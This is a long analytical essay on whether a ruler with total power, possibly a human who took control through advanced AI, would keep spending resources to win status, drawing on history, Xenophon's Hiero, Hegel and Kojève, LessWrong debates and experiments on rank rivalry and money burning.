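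Time's *Mounting a Golden Throne* put the cost of Bokassa's coronation at about $20 million, or 8 percent of the country's annual output of $250 million. New Histories (2010), a history magazine from the University of Sheffield, puts it at a quarter of the state's annual budget. World Socialist Movement's *Who'll mourn the Emperor?*, an article in a party magazine, puts it at almost 35 percent of a $70 million budget, or about $24 million. These estimates differ more on the size of the budget than on the cost. If France paid most of the bill, as the popular history site Rare Historical Photos reports, Bokassa spent much less of his state's money than the percentages suggest.

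Bokassa spent a quarter of a state budget on his coronation, but he did not have to hold a bigger one every year to stay level with Napoleon. He also copied only the ceremony, which cost far less than conquests would have. It isn't clear that he wanted to outdo Napoleon. He may have borrowed a famous ceremony to impress living people, including other heads of state, in which case the coronation is an example of the wish for admiration.

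### Rivalry close to a record

How hard a ruler tries to outdo a dead king might depend on how close the ruler has already come to doing so. In *Ranks and Rivals*, Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez (2006) ran eight studies, mostly with American students, in which people imagined that they and a rival held neighbouring places in a ranking. In one study, they imagined playing in a poker tournament with 500 players. If they played alone, they and the rival would each earn 5 percent more. If they teamed up, they would earn 10 percent more, but the rival would earn 25 percent more.

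Only 20 percent of participants chose to team up when they were in third place and the rival was in fourth. The share rose to 23 percent in sixth place, 47 percent in twelfth and 70 percent in twenty-fourth. So most people near the top would rather earn less than let a close rival gain more than they did.

People also became more competitive near other cutoffs, such as the bottom of a ranking or the last place that wins a prize. In another study, people imagined running a company on the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. One deal would raise their own profits and a rival's by 6 percent each. Without it, their own profits would rise by 5 percent and the rival's by 1 percent. In 103rd place, 79 percent took the deal, compared with 39 percent in third place and 50 percent in 500th place, where the rival was just off the list. In a third study, people in 100th place in a tournament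 rated their competitiveness at 6.05 out of 7 if only the top 100 won a bonus, but at 4.33 if the top 200 did.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that rivalry intensifies near any standard that people care about. A famous king's record could be such a standard, and the ruler's spending might jump when the record came within reach and fall again after the ruler passed it. This is a guess, because the participants described what they would do in invented situations, and each had a living rival of nearly equal rank.

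Garcia and Tor, in *Rankings, standards, and competition*, add that a rival's better result on a single task does not provoke this rivalry unless the rival threatens to pass people in the overall ranking. Dead kings can no longer rise in the ranking, so a ruler who has overtaken them all has little to defend. A living subject who writes a better poem than the ruler's might not provoke the ruler either, as long as the poem doesn't affect the ruler's overall rank.

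### Imagined rivals

Plutarch's *De Tranquillitate Animi*, an essay on peace of mind, describes Alexander weeping too, after the philosopher Anaxarchus tells him that there are infinitely many worlds. When his friends ask why, he says it is worth weeping that, with so many worlds, they have not yet become lords of even one. Many people now know a reversed version, in which he has run out of opponents and weeps because there are no more worlds to conquer. Plutarch's Alexander weeps because he has found a standard that he can never reach.

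An unreachable standard does not necessarily make people try harder. If there are infinitely many worlds, any finite number of them is a zero share, so an Alexander who cared only about his share would gain nothing by conquering another. If the total were finite but vast, a ruler with a ratio preference would still spend no more because of it, for the same reason that this ruler ignored changes in a living rival's spending. Both rulers would be unhappy about the size of the universe, but neither would build anything because of it. The thought of other worlds would keep Alexander fighting only if he valued each new conquest in itself.

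An imagined equal could be much more expensive than an infinite universe. Suppose the ruler believes that another ruler, somewhere out of reach, has the same income and tastes and spends whatever they do. In Bramoullé and Ghiglino's formula, the ruler's best spending *x* then satisfies *x* = 20 + 0.4*x*, which gives about 33. That is a third of the ruler's income, the same share that two real co-rulers would each spend. The share stays the same however rich the ruler becomes, because the imagined rival becomes richer too. The cosmic rival in Forethought's list of wants that might never level off could be imaginary in this way. A ruler who wants a monument that no successor will ever surpass has a similar problem, because they have to guess how much future people will be able to afford.

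But the ruler can also stop imagining the rival, or imagine a weaker one. Plutarch contrasts Alexander with the philosopher Crates, who also ruled none of the infinitely many worlds and owned little more than a bag and a tattered cloak, but laughed his way through life as if he were always at a festival. Plutarch begins the passage by claiming that reason can make every kind of life easy, so he evidently thought Alexander was making a mistake and could have stopped. But he was recommending philosophy, and he gives no example of a conqueror who took the advice.

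### Competing with oneself

Unlike a dead king's record, the ruler's own rises every time the ruler beats it. Late in Plutarch's *Life of Caesar*, after Caesar has defeated his rivals, his successes only make him want more glory, and he competes with himself as though with another man.

Economists explain this kind of behavior by habit formation, in which people judge what they have now against what they had before. This comparison involves no one else, so the resulting desire isn't strictly a desire for status. But it would help explain why a ruler might want one more tower for its own sake.

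Suppose the ruler's satisfaction from display in year *t* is

ln *x*ₜ − *h* ln *x*ₜ₋₁

where *x*ₜ is this year's spending, *x*ₜ₋₁ is last year's, and *h* is the strength of the habit, from 0 to 1. The ruler has been spending 1 unit a year for a long time, which gives a satisfaction of 0, and now doubles this to 2 units. Satisfaction rises to ln 2, or about 0.69. If the ruler goes on spending 2 units and *h* is 1, satisfaction is back at 0 the following year, because this year's level is no higher than last year's. If *h* is 0.5, satisfaction falls to about 0.35 and stays there.

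To keep satisfaction at 0.69 every year, the ruler would have to spend these amounts:

| Year | No habit (*h* = 0) | Partial habit (*h* = 0.5) | Full habit (*h* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.0 | 1,024 |

With a partial habit, spending approaches a ceiling of 2 raised to the power 1/(1 − *h*) units. The ceiling is 4 units in this example and 1,024 units if *h* is 0.9, but a sufficiently rich ruler could sustain even that forever. Steady satisfaction requires steady growth in spending only if the habit is full. Spending can grow slowly if the ruler accepts less satisfaction, but even 1 percent a year multiplies it about 21,000 times in a thousand years, and no finite stock of resources can support that growth indefinitely.

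With a full habit, wealth also produces surprisingly little satisfaction. When the yearly amounts are added up, all the years between the first and the last cancel out, leaving the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to initial spending. Raising spending a thousandfold therefore yields a total of 6.9, whether the ruler takes ten years or ten thousand. Over ten thousand years, that averages less than 0.001 per year. A ruler who understood this might decide that the next tower was not worth building, but one who kept expecting it to feel like the first would still build it.

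### Whether people get used to income and to status

The ruler's case depends on how close *h* is to 1, and *h* may differ between possessions and standing. Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2007), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, tested both with yearly surveys of West Germans from 1984 to 2000. People rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Status was the prestige of their occupation, on a scale based on surveys in about sixty countries. The data covered 7,812 people, but the main tests for adaptation needed five consecutive years of records and used 3,818 of them. The estimates compare each person with themselves in other years, so they do not simply reflect cheerful people having better jobs.

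People seemed to get used to income. Each unit of log income initially raised life satisfaction by 0.23 points, but 0.15 points of this, or 65 percent, disappeared within four years. Taken literally, these estimates mean that someone whose income doubled would need it to keep rising, to about seven times the original level, to keep the first year's gain permanently. But the remaining 0.08 was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the data also fit full adaptation, in which income would have to rise indefinitely to maintain the gain.

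The effect of status didn't fade. It was 0.16 at first and 0.22 after four years. If rulers are like this, someone who has reached the top might stay satisfied without climbing further. The evidence is weak, however, because status did not change from one year to the next in 81 percent of the observations, and the estimated changes after the first year could easily be due to chance. Di Tella and colleagues could not rule out that people never get used to status, but they did not show this to be true.

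Their most striking estimate is even less reliable. They estimate that, over five years, a standard rise in status did as much for happiness as 2.85 standard rises in income. But they calculate this ratio by dividing by a long-run income effect of only 0.02, with a standard error of 0.06, so a slightly different sample could have given a very different result. They also found that supporters of left-wing parties got used to income but not to status, while supporters of right-wing parties got used to status but not to income. There may therefore be no single *h* that applies to everyone, and an estimate for a whole population may not apply to a particular ruler.

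In *The joy of gratifications*, Otto, Dekker and colleagues (2021) followed German employees who moved into management between 1992 and 2018. They came to a less reassuring conclusion about status, that promotions raise job satisfaction for no more than about a year. Their estimates are less conclusive. People who rose within the same company gained 0.21 standard deviations in job satisfaction at first and lost only 0.07 the next year, but the margin of error for that loss included both no loss and a complete one. The fading was clearest among men in this group, who gained 0.27 and then lost 0.25, but they had only 99 promotions between them. Job satisfaction may also behave differently from life satisfaction.

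The finding about income has held up less well. In *People do not adapt to income changes* (2018), Kaiser reanalysed the German survey with data up to 2015, added a British survey, and found no significant adaptation to income in either. Kaiser attributes the earlier result mainly to household size. Living in a larger household lowers satisfaction only slightly at first, but the effect grows over several years. If an analysis leaves out this delay, the growing effect looks like people getting used to their income. Kaiser's later article, *People do not adapt* (2020), reaches the same conclusion with British data up to 2017.

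If Kaiser is right, habit may be a much weaker reason to expect endless building than it first seems. Kaiser also finds that satisfaction falls when the incomes of similar people rise, and that this effect does not wear off and may even grow. In countries where everyone gets richer together, the gain from one's own income and the loss from other people's roughly cancel out. A ruler without peers could get richer without this loss, so the gain would last.

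The very rich may be different, though. Di Tella and MacCulloch, in *Happiness Adaptation to Income Beyond Basic Needs*, report adaptation among wealthy Germans and in the richer half of European countries, where it could take more than five years. Kaiser's criticism may also apply to the German results, since they come from the same survey, and the wealthy Germans were still far less rich than the ruler.

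People who have long been at the top would tell us more than people who have just moved up. Georgellis, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Occupational status and life satisfaction in the UK*, found that British men became more satisfied with life as they moved into higher-status occupations, but found little sign of this among women. Among men who never changed level, those in high-status occupations were more satisfied than those in the middle, which suggests that long familiarity with high status doesn't remove its appeal. But men who stayed at the bottom were also more satisfied than those in the middle, so status can't be the whole explanation.

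Georgellis and colleagues also describe work by Zhou and others on the same British survey. Workers who gained status had a brief rise in job satisfaction, while those who lost it had a much larger and longer fall. The ruler cannot move any higher but could still lose their position. If the ruler reacts as these workers did, the pleasure of reaching the top may soon wear off, while the prospect of losing that position remains a reason to spend.

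## Whether admiration from subjects can satisfy

A ruler who wants admiration needs an audience, unlike one who competes with the dead or with their own past. Billions of subjects can provide that audience without being the ruler's peers. But according to an old argument, their admiration cannot satisfy the ruler, who knows that praise means little from people who depend on him or her for everything. If that is right, the ruler might stop wanting praise, look for people whose praise means more, or demand more praise from the same subjects. These responses would place very different demands on resources.

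### Hiero's complaint

Xenophon set out the argument in *Hiero*, an imaginary conversation written in the fourth century BC. The poet Simonides asks Hiero, who was a private citizen before he became tyrant of Syracuse, how the two lives compare. Hiero insists that a tyrant's life is worse in almost every way.

Simonides suggests that tyrants at least hear plenty of praise and no abuse. Hiero replies that silence gives him no pleasure when he knows the silent people think ill of him, and neither does praise he suspects is flattery. Simonides concedes that praise is sweetest from people who are completely free. Hiero says the same of love, and wants affection from his favourite, Dailochus, only if it is given willingly. Ordinary people can take a loved one's kindness as a sign of affection because nothing compels it, but frightened people imitate affection as well as they can, so a tyrant can't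 trust the kindness he receives. Hiero adds that those who plot against tyrants are most often the ones who pretended to love them most.

Later in Xenophon's dialogue, Simonides claims that the love of honour separates men from animals and explains why anyone puts up with the burdens of ruling. He says that everyone rises for a tyrant, makes way for him in the street and glorifies him. Hiero answers that these are not honours. People who rise because they must do not mean to honour their oppressor, and most people give presents to a man they hate precisely when they have reason to fear him. Real honour, he says, comes from people who believe a man can do them good and who willingly praise him and make way for him.

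Hiero also says that tyrants get rid of the people whose praise would be worth having. They can recognise merit as well as anyone, but they fear that the brave might fight for freedom, that the wise might plot, and that the crowd might want the just as leaders. This leaves only the unjust, the self-indulgent and the servile for tyrants to use. A ruler's audience could therefore get worse over time even if nobody in it became more afraid.

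Hiero also does not enjoy being richer than his subjects. He compares the tyrant to an athlete who gets no satisfaction from beating amateurs but hates losing to a real opponent. A tyrant's real opponents are other monarchs, and it pains him to have less than they do. A ruler without other monarchs would escape that pain, but he could surpass only his subjects, which would not satisfy him.

Hiero is a character in a dialogue, and he may not be sincere. When Simonides asks why no tyrant gives up power if it is so miserable, Hiero says that he could never repay everyone he has robbed or serve all the prison terms he has imposed. A man who enjoyed power and wanted to discourage competitors might say the same. Hiero also admits that tyrants fear the wise, and Simonides has a reputation for wisdom. The political philosopher Leo Strauss, who studied the dialogue in *On Tyranny* (1948), thought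 that this fear affected what Hiero tells Simonides.

In the second half of the dialogue, Simonides argues that a ruler can win real affection, because a greeting, a compliment or a gift pleases people more when it comes from a ruler than from a private citizen. Hiero objects that rulers also have to collect money, punish people and pay mercenaries, which makes them hated. Simonides advises him to leave punishment to others and hand out the prizes himself, to have the mercenaries protect everyone, and to spend on walls, temples and harbours before his own palace.

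Much of this advice would be easier to follow for a ruler who could rely on machines. Such a ruler would need no taxes or hired soldiers, so several of the reasons people hate Hiero would disappear. But Simonides also tells Hiero to stop racing chariots against private citizens, who will envy him if he wins and laugh at him if he loses. Simonides says that if Hiero instead competes with the heads of other states to make his city the most prosperous, all mankind will praise him. A sole ruler could make the subjects prosper, but would have no other state to surpass and no foreigners to judge the result without owing the ruler anything.

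### Hegel's master and Kojève's tyrant

Hiero's problem is that his subjects may be lying. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel described a problem that would remain even if they were sincere. The Russian-born French philosopher Alexandre Kojève treated this part of the book as the key to all of human history, and Frost (2023) summarises his version in *Global Governance and Justice*.

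Two people each demand that the other recognise their worth, but neither will recognise the other's, so they fight purely for prestige. One of them comes to care more about staying alive than about winning, gives in, and becomes the other's slave. The winner, now the master, has the recognition he risked his life for, but it doesn't satisfy him, because he does not recognise the slave's worth and so thinks the slave's opinion worthless.

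This argument assumes that recognition satisfies people only when it comes from someone they respect. That seems true of some kinds of admiration, since a mathematician would usually rather impress another mathematician than a passer-by. But singers enjoy applause from large crowds whose musical judgement they may not respect, so the assumption probably doesn't hold for everyone.

In Kojève's account, slaves win recognition as equals over many centuries through their work. The things they make become evidence of their worth, while the master only consumes them. If machines did all the work, subjects would have no such way to prove their worth to themselves or to the ruler. The ruler would then gain new peers only by deciding to create them.

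Kojève thought that rulers had a reason to make that decision. In *Tyranny and Wisdom*, his review of Strauss's book, he argued that Hiero's talk of affection is imprecise, and that people want recognition from those they recognise in return. A ruler who wants as much of such recognition as possible will free slaves, emancipate women, make children less dependent on their families, and raise everyone's prosperity and education, at home and abroad. Frost reports that Kojève thought the ruler will be fully satisfied only at the head of a "universal and homogeneous state", which includes all of humanity and has no class distinctions.

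Kojève saw no limit in principle on how many people can recognise a leader, but his ruler's desire for recognition is fully satisfied once everyone alive is a citizen whose recognition counts. The desire would keep growing only if the ruler could create new people to do the recognising, a possibility Kojève did not consider.

It is harder to see how the ruler would stay in control. Citizens with equal rights can admire someone else, and they might not keep one person at the head of the state forever. A ruler who wanted the satisfaction Kojève describes might have to give up the position that was supposed to provide it.

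In his reply to Kojève, Strauss denied that people of the highest type want recognition above all. He wrote that neither the Bible nor the Greek moralists encourage every statesman to seek authority over everyone in order to win universal recognition. He also doubted that the citizens would be satisfied even if they had every reason to be, because people do not always act reasonably. Since wise people do not want to rule, he expected an unwise tyrant to take power. The people who were supposed to give their recognition freely would then be subjects again. Strauss's prediction about who would rule seems at least as plausible as Kojève's, especially when the ruler no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

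They also disagreed about how large an audience people need. Strauss thought that politicians look to the many, while philosophers, if they want recognition at all, look to a few competent judges. Kojève replied that there is no reason to limit the audience in advance. He argued that someone whose ideas convince nobody cannot tell whether the ideas are true or mad, and that a small circle of friends may share the same prejudice, so the philosopher has to convince more and more people. A ruler who wants to know whether they deserve admiration has a similar problem, because courtiers may all agree for the same bad reason. Asking the whole population helps only if most people do not share that reason, but everyone who depends on the ruler does.

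### When praise is worth something

A simple calculation makes Hiero's difficulty more precise. Suppose the ruler thinks there is an even chance that any given subject admires them. Everyone who admires the ruler says so. Those who do not admire the ruler offer praise anyway with probability *q*, out of fear or in the hope of a favour. After hearing a subject's praise, the ruler should put the chance that it is sincere at

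0.5/(0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1/(1 + *q*)

If only one in ten of the unimpressed would flatter the ruler, the chance that someone who praises the ruler is an admirer is about 91 percent. If half of them would, it is 67 percent. If all of them would, it is 50 percent, which is what the ruler believed before hearing any praise, so the ruler learns nothing from praise, however many people offer it. The ruler would learn more if some people stayed silent, because they would clearly not be admirers. To get informative praise, the ruler therefore has to make silence safe. This costs very little money, but the ruler must put up with learning who is unimpressed.

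Subjects who are safe from punishment can still depend on the ruler, so their praise may be self-interested. Ordinary prestige also involves self-interest, if Henrich and Gil-White are right that people defer to the skilled in order to learn from them. A young hunter who flatters the best hunter in the camp hopes to learn from him, but the flattery still means something because the young hunter could have flattered someone else. Praise from people who need the ruler can therefore be worth having, provided that they could also get what they need elsewhere.

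That condition fails for food, housing and safety if the ruler controls them all. It may hold for skills. Nobody has to imitate the ruler's poetry in private, so finding that people did would give the ruler better evidence of prestige than any public ceremony could. But people might prefer a subject's poetry. Prestige in Henrich and Gil-White's sense can go to someone with no power, and a person could own the whole world without having any skill that others wanted to learn.

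Their theory also gives a reason why the wish for prestige might outlast its usefulness. If people evolved to want admirers because admirers brought gifts and help, a ruler who needs neither may still want admirers, just as people with plenty to eat still like sugar. It would then matter less whether praise was informative and more whether it looked and sounded like the kind that used to bring benefits.

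The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit reach a compatible view by a different argument in *The Economy of Esteem* (2004). They treat esteem as an attitude, which nobody can adopt simply because they were paid to. A bad violinist can pay people to say the playing was beautiful, but not to think so. People can, however, trade things that help produce esteem, such as attention, a favourable mention or their company. The ruler can buy as much of these as they like, which matters because nobody can admire an achievement they haven't heard of.

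The ruler can also pay for achievements that people admire. Someone who used their wealth to end a common disease would probably win some sincere admiration, even from people who resented their power. The argument that dependent subjects can give only worthless praise is therefore too strong. The ruler has more means than anyone else of giving people reasons for admiration, even though they can't force it.

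The cost of winning admiration depends on the standard that subjects use. For Brennan and Pettit, esteem depends partly on how a performance compares with what others do. With no other rulers for comparison, subjects might judge a ruler's generosity by what the ruler could have given. If they admire only someone who gives away a tenth of their wealth, for example, a ruler who becomes a thousand times richer has to give a thousand times more to earn the same admiration. The ruler would then spend a fixed share of any fortune on winning esteem, but most of that share would go to the people whose esteem the ruler wanted.

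### Rulers who don't mind

Hiero is unhappy because he notices the flattery. Other rulers might not. A ruler who believes that only a tenth of unimpressed subjects would flatter them will take most praise as sincere, even if all of those subjects would. The people around the ruler have good reasons to encourage this mistake, and Hiero's account of who survives at court suggests that those most likely to correct it would leave or die first. Self-deceived rulers might be satisfied with a few hundred attentive courtiers, and would then have no need to look for peers or build anything more impressive.

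Some rulers may not want esteem. Hiero himself says that taking something from an unwilling enemy would be an exquisite pleasure, though he wants nothing unwilling from a person he loves. Dominance is based on fear, so insincere praise from frightened people is not a problem for a ruler who mainly wants to frighten them. Such a ruler may even enjoy hearing people say what they plainly do not believe.

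The person who ends up in control may be more likely than most to feel this way. In the 2025 Forethought essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson expects those willing to seize power to have more "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness). But Davidson also points out that people often behave badly because it is useful, and that a secure world leader with abundant technology has less to gain from mistreating others. A ruler who had frightened people only to stay safe could therefore stop, but one who enjoyed frightening them would still have a reason to continue.

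The ruler might instead want a large number of admirers and not care what any of them thinks in detail. In that case neither Hiero's doubts nor Hegel's apply, but one person can be aware of only so many admirers. If the ruler spent sixteen hours a day receiving subjects for one minute each, they could receive about 350,000 a year, and would need more than 28,000 years to get through ten billion. The ruler would know of nearly all their admirers only as a figure in a report. A false report would please the ruler just as much if they believed it, and would take almost no resources to produce, so the ruler would need real admirers only if they insisted that the figure be true.

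### Chosen and artificial companions

People on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, recently debated this question for a ruler who commands advanced AI. The writer TsviBT conjectures that making one person emperor of everything within humanity's reach might turn out well in the very long run, partly because nearly everyone has a deep wish to share thoughts and efforts with someone else and to understand and be understood. This other person must be "truly external and truly a peer", with some authority over their own future, so a ruler who had completely subjugated everyone else could not satisfy the wish.

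The argument resembles Kojève's, with companionship in place of recognition, but is more tentative. TsviBT allows that the wish may be weak enough for other desires to override it, and says it is unclear whether an immortal Genghis Khan would still want to dominate everyone after a thousand years.

The critic Thane Ruthenis answers that the ruler could satisfy the wish without freeing anybody. Dictators already surround themselves with people who agree with them, and a ruler with superhuman AI could do this perfectly. The ruler could choose a small circle of like-minded friends, or have the AI create suitable companions, and hand the rest of humanity over to machines. Ruthenis points out that a group of racists who talk only to one another does not usually become less racist. The ruler could also alter their own mind, or make early decisions that nobody could later reverse.

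TsviBT replies that after a very long time in such a closed world, the group would have stopped talking about race and turned to mathematics, art and other subjects that never run out. They might eventually notice that the people they had shut out were interesting in these ways too. Ruthenis thinks that the AI would keep producing companions who never challenged the group's prejudices, and that the group's members could erase their memories to relieve boredom. TsviBT adds that most people would not replace the people they love with improved versions, even if they could.

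That last point seems right about people the ruler already loves, but there might be only a dozen of them, and it gives the ruler no reason to care about the billions of others. TsviBT also argues that knowing more about someone increases the capacity to love them more than the capacity to hate them. Another commenter objects that spouses know each other better than almost anyone, yet many marriages end in bitter divorces. TsviBT answers that the claim is about capacity, and about thousands or millions of years. Nobody can test it on that scale. At present, there is more evidence for Ruthenis's picture of rulers who retreat among agreeable people, at least over a human lifetime.

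Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay, disagreed about whether AIs could satisfy people's social desires. One argued that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want is about other people. Whether they want unconditional love or want everyone to cower before them, an AI imitation would not satisfy them. Another predicted that people will find AIs "just as satisfying to be peers with", since an AI could be funnier, braver, friendlier and cleverer than any human. This commenter also considered a silicon mind no less real than a biological one, and thought an uncaring dictator would therefore have a motive to replace human peers. The first commenter conceded that the popularity of chatbots hints at this, but guessed that the desire for other humans is too deep for most people to give up.

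Both are guesses about what people will like. Whether the companion can refuse may matter more than what it is made of. An AI built to admire the ruler whatever they do could be sincere, which is more than Hiero could hope for. But the ruler couldn't learn from its admiration whether they deserved it, since the AI would have admired anyone in their place. A ruler who wanted pleasant company might not care, but one who wanted TsviBT's kind of peer would need an AI that could disagree with them, leave, and pursue its own plans, which would mean giving up complete control over it.

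### What the ruler would spend

The least demanding outcome is that the ruler stops wanting admiration. Hiero, if he is sincere, has already lost the pleasure that praise once gave him. Such a ruler might keep a modest court out of habit and turn to something else. But people often go on wanting things that disappoint them, and Hiero is still upset about the honours he lacks. Disappointment with praise is therefore weak evidence that the wish for it will disappear. Self-deception and a small circle of companions would require about as little, without any change in the desire.

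A ruler who restored real peers might give up a great deal, though the resources would not necessarily be used up. If the ruler divided everything equally with nine others, the ruler would keep a tenth and the rest would serve the peers' aims, which might be better or worse than the ruler's. The ruler would also bring back the rivalry whose end had made it possible to gain status with few resources.

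Giving subjects enough independence to withhold their praise would take much less. Giving ten billion people an unconditional $50,000 a year each would take $500 trillion, about five times what the whole world now produces. A ruler with a million times today's world output would spend one part in 200,000 of it. But if the ruler could stop the payments at will, people would have as much reason to flatter as before. The ruler would therefore have to give up that power, which someone who had taken control of everything might find harder than paying.

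Increasing the number of admirers could take far more resources. A ruler who valued each new admirer as much as the last, and could create people or AIs to admire them, could use every available resource. If satisfaction grew only with the logarithm of the number of admirers, going from ten billion to a hundred billion would please the ruler as much as going from one billion to ten billion. Each such tenfold increase would take ten times the resources of the one before, assuming every admirer required the same amount. The ruler might stop early or continue for a very long time, depending on what else they wanted.

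Distance might also discourage this kind of ruler. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so news of admirers there would take at least 2.5 million years to arrive. One commenter under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that even very power-hungry people rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies, and that a dictator would mostly affect the places they could see or talk to. Another disagrees, because many people have firm views about how everyone should live, and because someone who cared only about their own survival would want those galaxies for fuel. Neither reason has much to do with admiration. A ruler who wanted an audience would get little from admirers in another galaxy unless knowing they existed was enough.

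## Staying ahead by holding others down

A ruler can keep a higher status than their subjects by building a taller tower, or by forbidding the subjects to build tall ones. A ban takes no stone and very little labour, so a ruler's desire for status could do great harm to other people while using few resources.

The opera singer Maria Callas reportedly demanded that any opera house where she performed pay her one dollar more than its next best-paid singer. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, takes the story from the psychologist Steven Pinker and points out that Callas has to move down in rank for anyone else to move up. If the next singer earns $1,000, Callas needs $1,001, but if the house cuts the other singer's fee to $500, $501 satisfies the demand equally well. Callas herself presumably liked money too, and may have meant the demand as a bargaining move. But someone who cared only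 about rank would be just as happy in a poor opera house as in a rich one.

A ruler with a rank preference is already first and has no reason to take anything from the subjects until one of them comes close. A ruler who cares about the size of the lead has more reason, because taking a coin from the richest subject widens the lead as much as adding a coin to the ruler's own display, and may cost much less. A ratio preference is the most dangerous if the ruler can take what others have. Suppose the ruler has a million coins and the richest subject has 100. Taking 50 from that subject doubles the ratio between them, which would otherwise require another million coins. The ruler would then have to reduce every other subject with more than 50 coins to 50, which would require a general rule.

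### Fouquet's château

Louis XIV brought down Nicolas Fouquet, a subject who had outshone him. Fouquet ran France's finances, and at Vaux-le-Vicomte, south-east of Paris, he built a château and gardens finer than anything the young king had built. On 17 August 1661 he entertained Louis there with a banquet, fireworks and a new comedy by Molière. Less than three weeks later, Louis had him arrested. After a three-year trial, the judges sentenced Fouquet to banishment, but the king changed this to life imprisonment. Louis also hired the architect, the painter and the garden designer of Vaux to work at Versailles.

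Envy may have had little to do with the arrest. Historians generally think Louis decided on it months before the party. Fouquet had fortified Belle-Île, an island off Brittany, and had friends throughout the government. Both were alarming so soon after the civil wars of Louis's childhood. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, who wanted to control the finances himself, kept giving the king evidence against Fouquet. In the biography *Fouquet* (1987), the historian Daniel Dessert argues that Fouquet was largely a scapegoat for Cardinal Mazarin, the late chief minister, who had made an even larger fortune from the same financial system with Colbert's help.

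A ruler without rivals would have less to fear from a subject like Fouquet, but might still dislike being outshone. Whatever Louis's motive, removing Fouquet was far easier than outbuilding him, which took decades. Louis needed a few musketeers and a long trial to remove him, and he took many of the château's tapestries, statues and orange trees.

Holding down a poet costs a ruler even less money. Tacitus writes in the *Annals* that Nero, who had ambitions as a poet himself, tried to suppress the poet Lucan's fame and forbade him to show his work. Tacitus was hostile to Nero, so the motive is uncertain. But the ban put Nero in danger, since Lucan went on to join a conspiracy to kill him. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not have to worry about that.

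### Laws on dress and houses

Many societies have had sumptuary laws, which limit what people may wear, eat or build, often according to rank. In England, a 1574 proclamation by Elizabeth I reserved purple silk, the richest cloth of gold and sable fur for the royal family, though dukes, marquesses and earls could use them in certain garments, such as doublets. It allotted other fabrics and trimmings to people of lower rank by title and income.

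In Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868), the rules also covered houses. Lafcadio Hearn's *Japan: An Attempt at Interpretation* (1904) describes regulations for farmers that depended on the value of their property, measured in koku of rice. One koku was roughly enough to feed a person for a year. A farmer with 100 koku could build a house sixty feet long, but needed special permission to roof it with tiles. A farmer with 20 koku was limited to a house thirty-six feet long.

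Neither government enforced its rules consistently. Wilfrid Hooper, in *The Tudor Sumptuary Laws* (1915), found little sign of regular prosecution. London officials arrested a servant, Richard Walweyn, in 1565 for wearing outrageously large hose, but the Crown had to keep repeating its orders. Parliament repealed the dress laws in 1604. In Japan, people joked about "three-day laws", and rich merchants hid expensive silk linings under plain cloth. The shogunate occasionally made an example of someone. In 1705 it confiscated the fortune of the Yodoya, an Osaka merchant house, officially for living above its station. But many lords owed the Yodoya money, so that may not have been the real reason.

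These laws also had purposes other than protecting status. In her proclamation, Elizabeth complained that money was leaving the country to pay for foreign luxuries and that young gentlemen were ruining themselves to dress well. When the laws did protect status, they mostly protected nobles and samurai from richer commoners, since few people could outdress the monarch. A sole ruler with no aristocracy to please might not bother with such detailed rules.

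A sole ruler who did want such rules could enforce them much more easily. Tudor and Tokugawa officials had to track what people bought from thousands of independent tailors, weavers and builders. A ruler who owned the mills and the land could refuse to supply the silk or the building plot.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes an experiment at the University of Warwick with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. The participants first won money by betting over ten rounds. Two people in each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, received 130 units of play money a round while the others received 100, and were then given another 500. After the gift, the favoured pair had about £11 each on average and the other two about £6. Everyone could see what the others had and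 could anonymously pay between 2 and 25 pence per pound to destroy any amount of it. Nobody could make money by doing this.

Even so, 62.5 percent of the participants paid to destroy other people's winnings, and the average participant lost 48.7 percent of their earnings. A higher price did not reduce the number of people who did this, although they destroyed less when the price was 25 pence. At that price, which Zizzo and Oswald had expected to stop most of the destruction, participants still gave up nearly 15 percent of their own earnings on average.

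Later experiments have usually found less destruction. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. People chose to destroy in about 30 percent of all decisions, and in 23 percent of decisions in money-burning games.

Some of this destruction comes from fear. In the Warwick experiment, participants could burn one another's money, and one favoured participant who expected to be "fried" by the others explained, "So I fried them first". *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments in which only one player could destroy and the victim could not strike back. The share of players who chose to destroy ranged from zero to 15.5 percent. In one of these experiments, the rate was 77.8 percent when both players could strike and zero when only one could. A ruler whom nobody can harm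 is like the player who could strike without being struck.

Another objection is that people burn other people's money because they think the owners got it unfairly, rather than because they care about rank. Zizzo and Oswald's own results support this. The poorer participants destroyed much more of the money from arbitrary gifts than of the money from betting, which suggests that they cared about more than how much others had. Karakostas and colleagues also find that people destroy less often when everyone gets their money by a fair procedure.

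But fairness can't explain everything. Celse (2021), in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, studied 184 people who each had less money than a partner who could not retaliate. The computer assigned the money at random in one version, while in the other it depended on how fast people could click a mouse. About 32 percent burned some of their partner's money in the first version and 39 percent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who burned money used 6.4 of the ten possible units of destruction when it was earned and only 3.3 when it was not. If they had been correcting unfairness, they should have destroyed less of it when it was earned. Celse suggests that envy is stronger when people have made an effort in vain. However, burning all ten units only made the two incomes equal, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone wanted to be ahead.

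In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) come closer to isolating the effect of rank. They paid everyone the same flat wage, so rank did not affect pay. Some participants still paid to sabotage other people's work or inflate their own results to move up the ranking.

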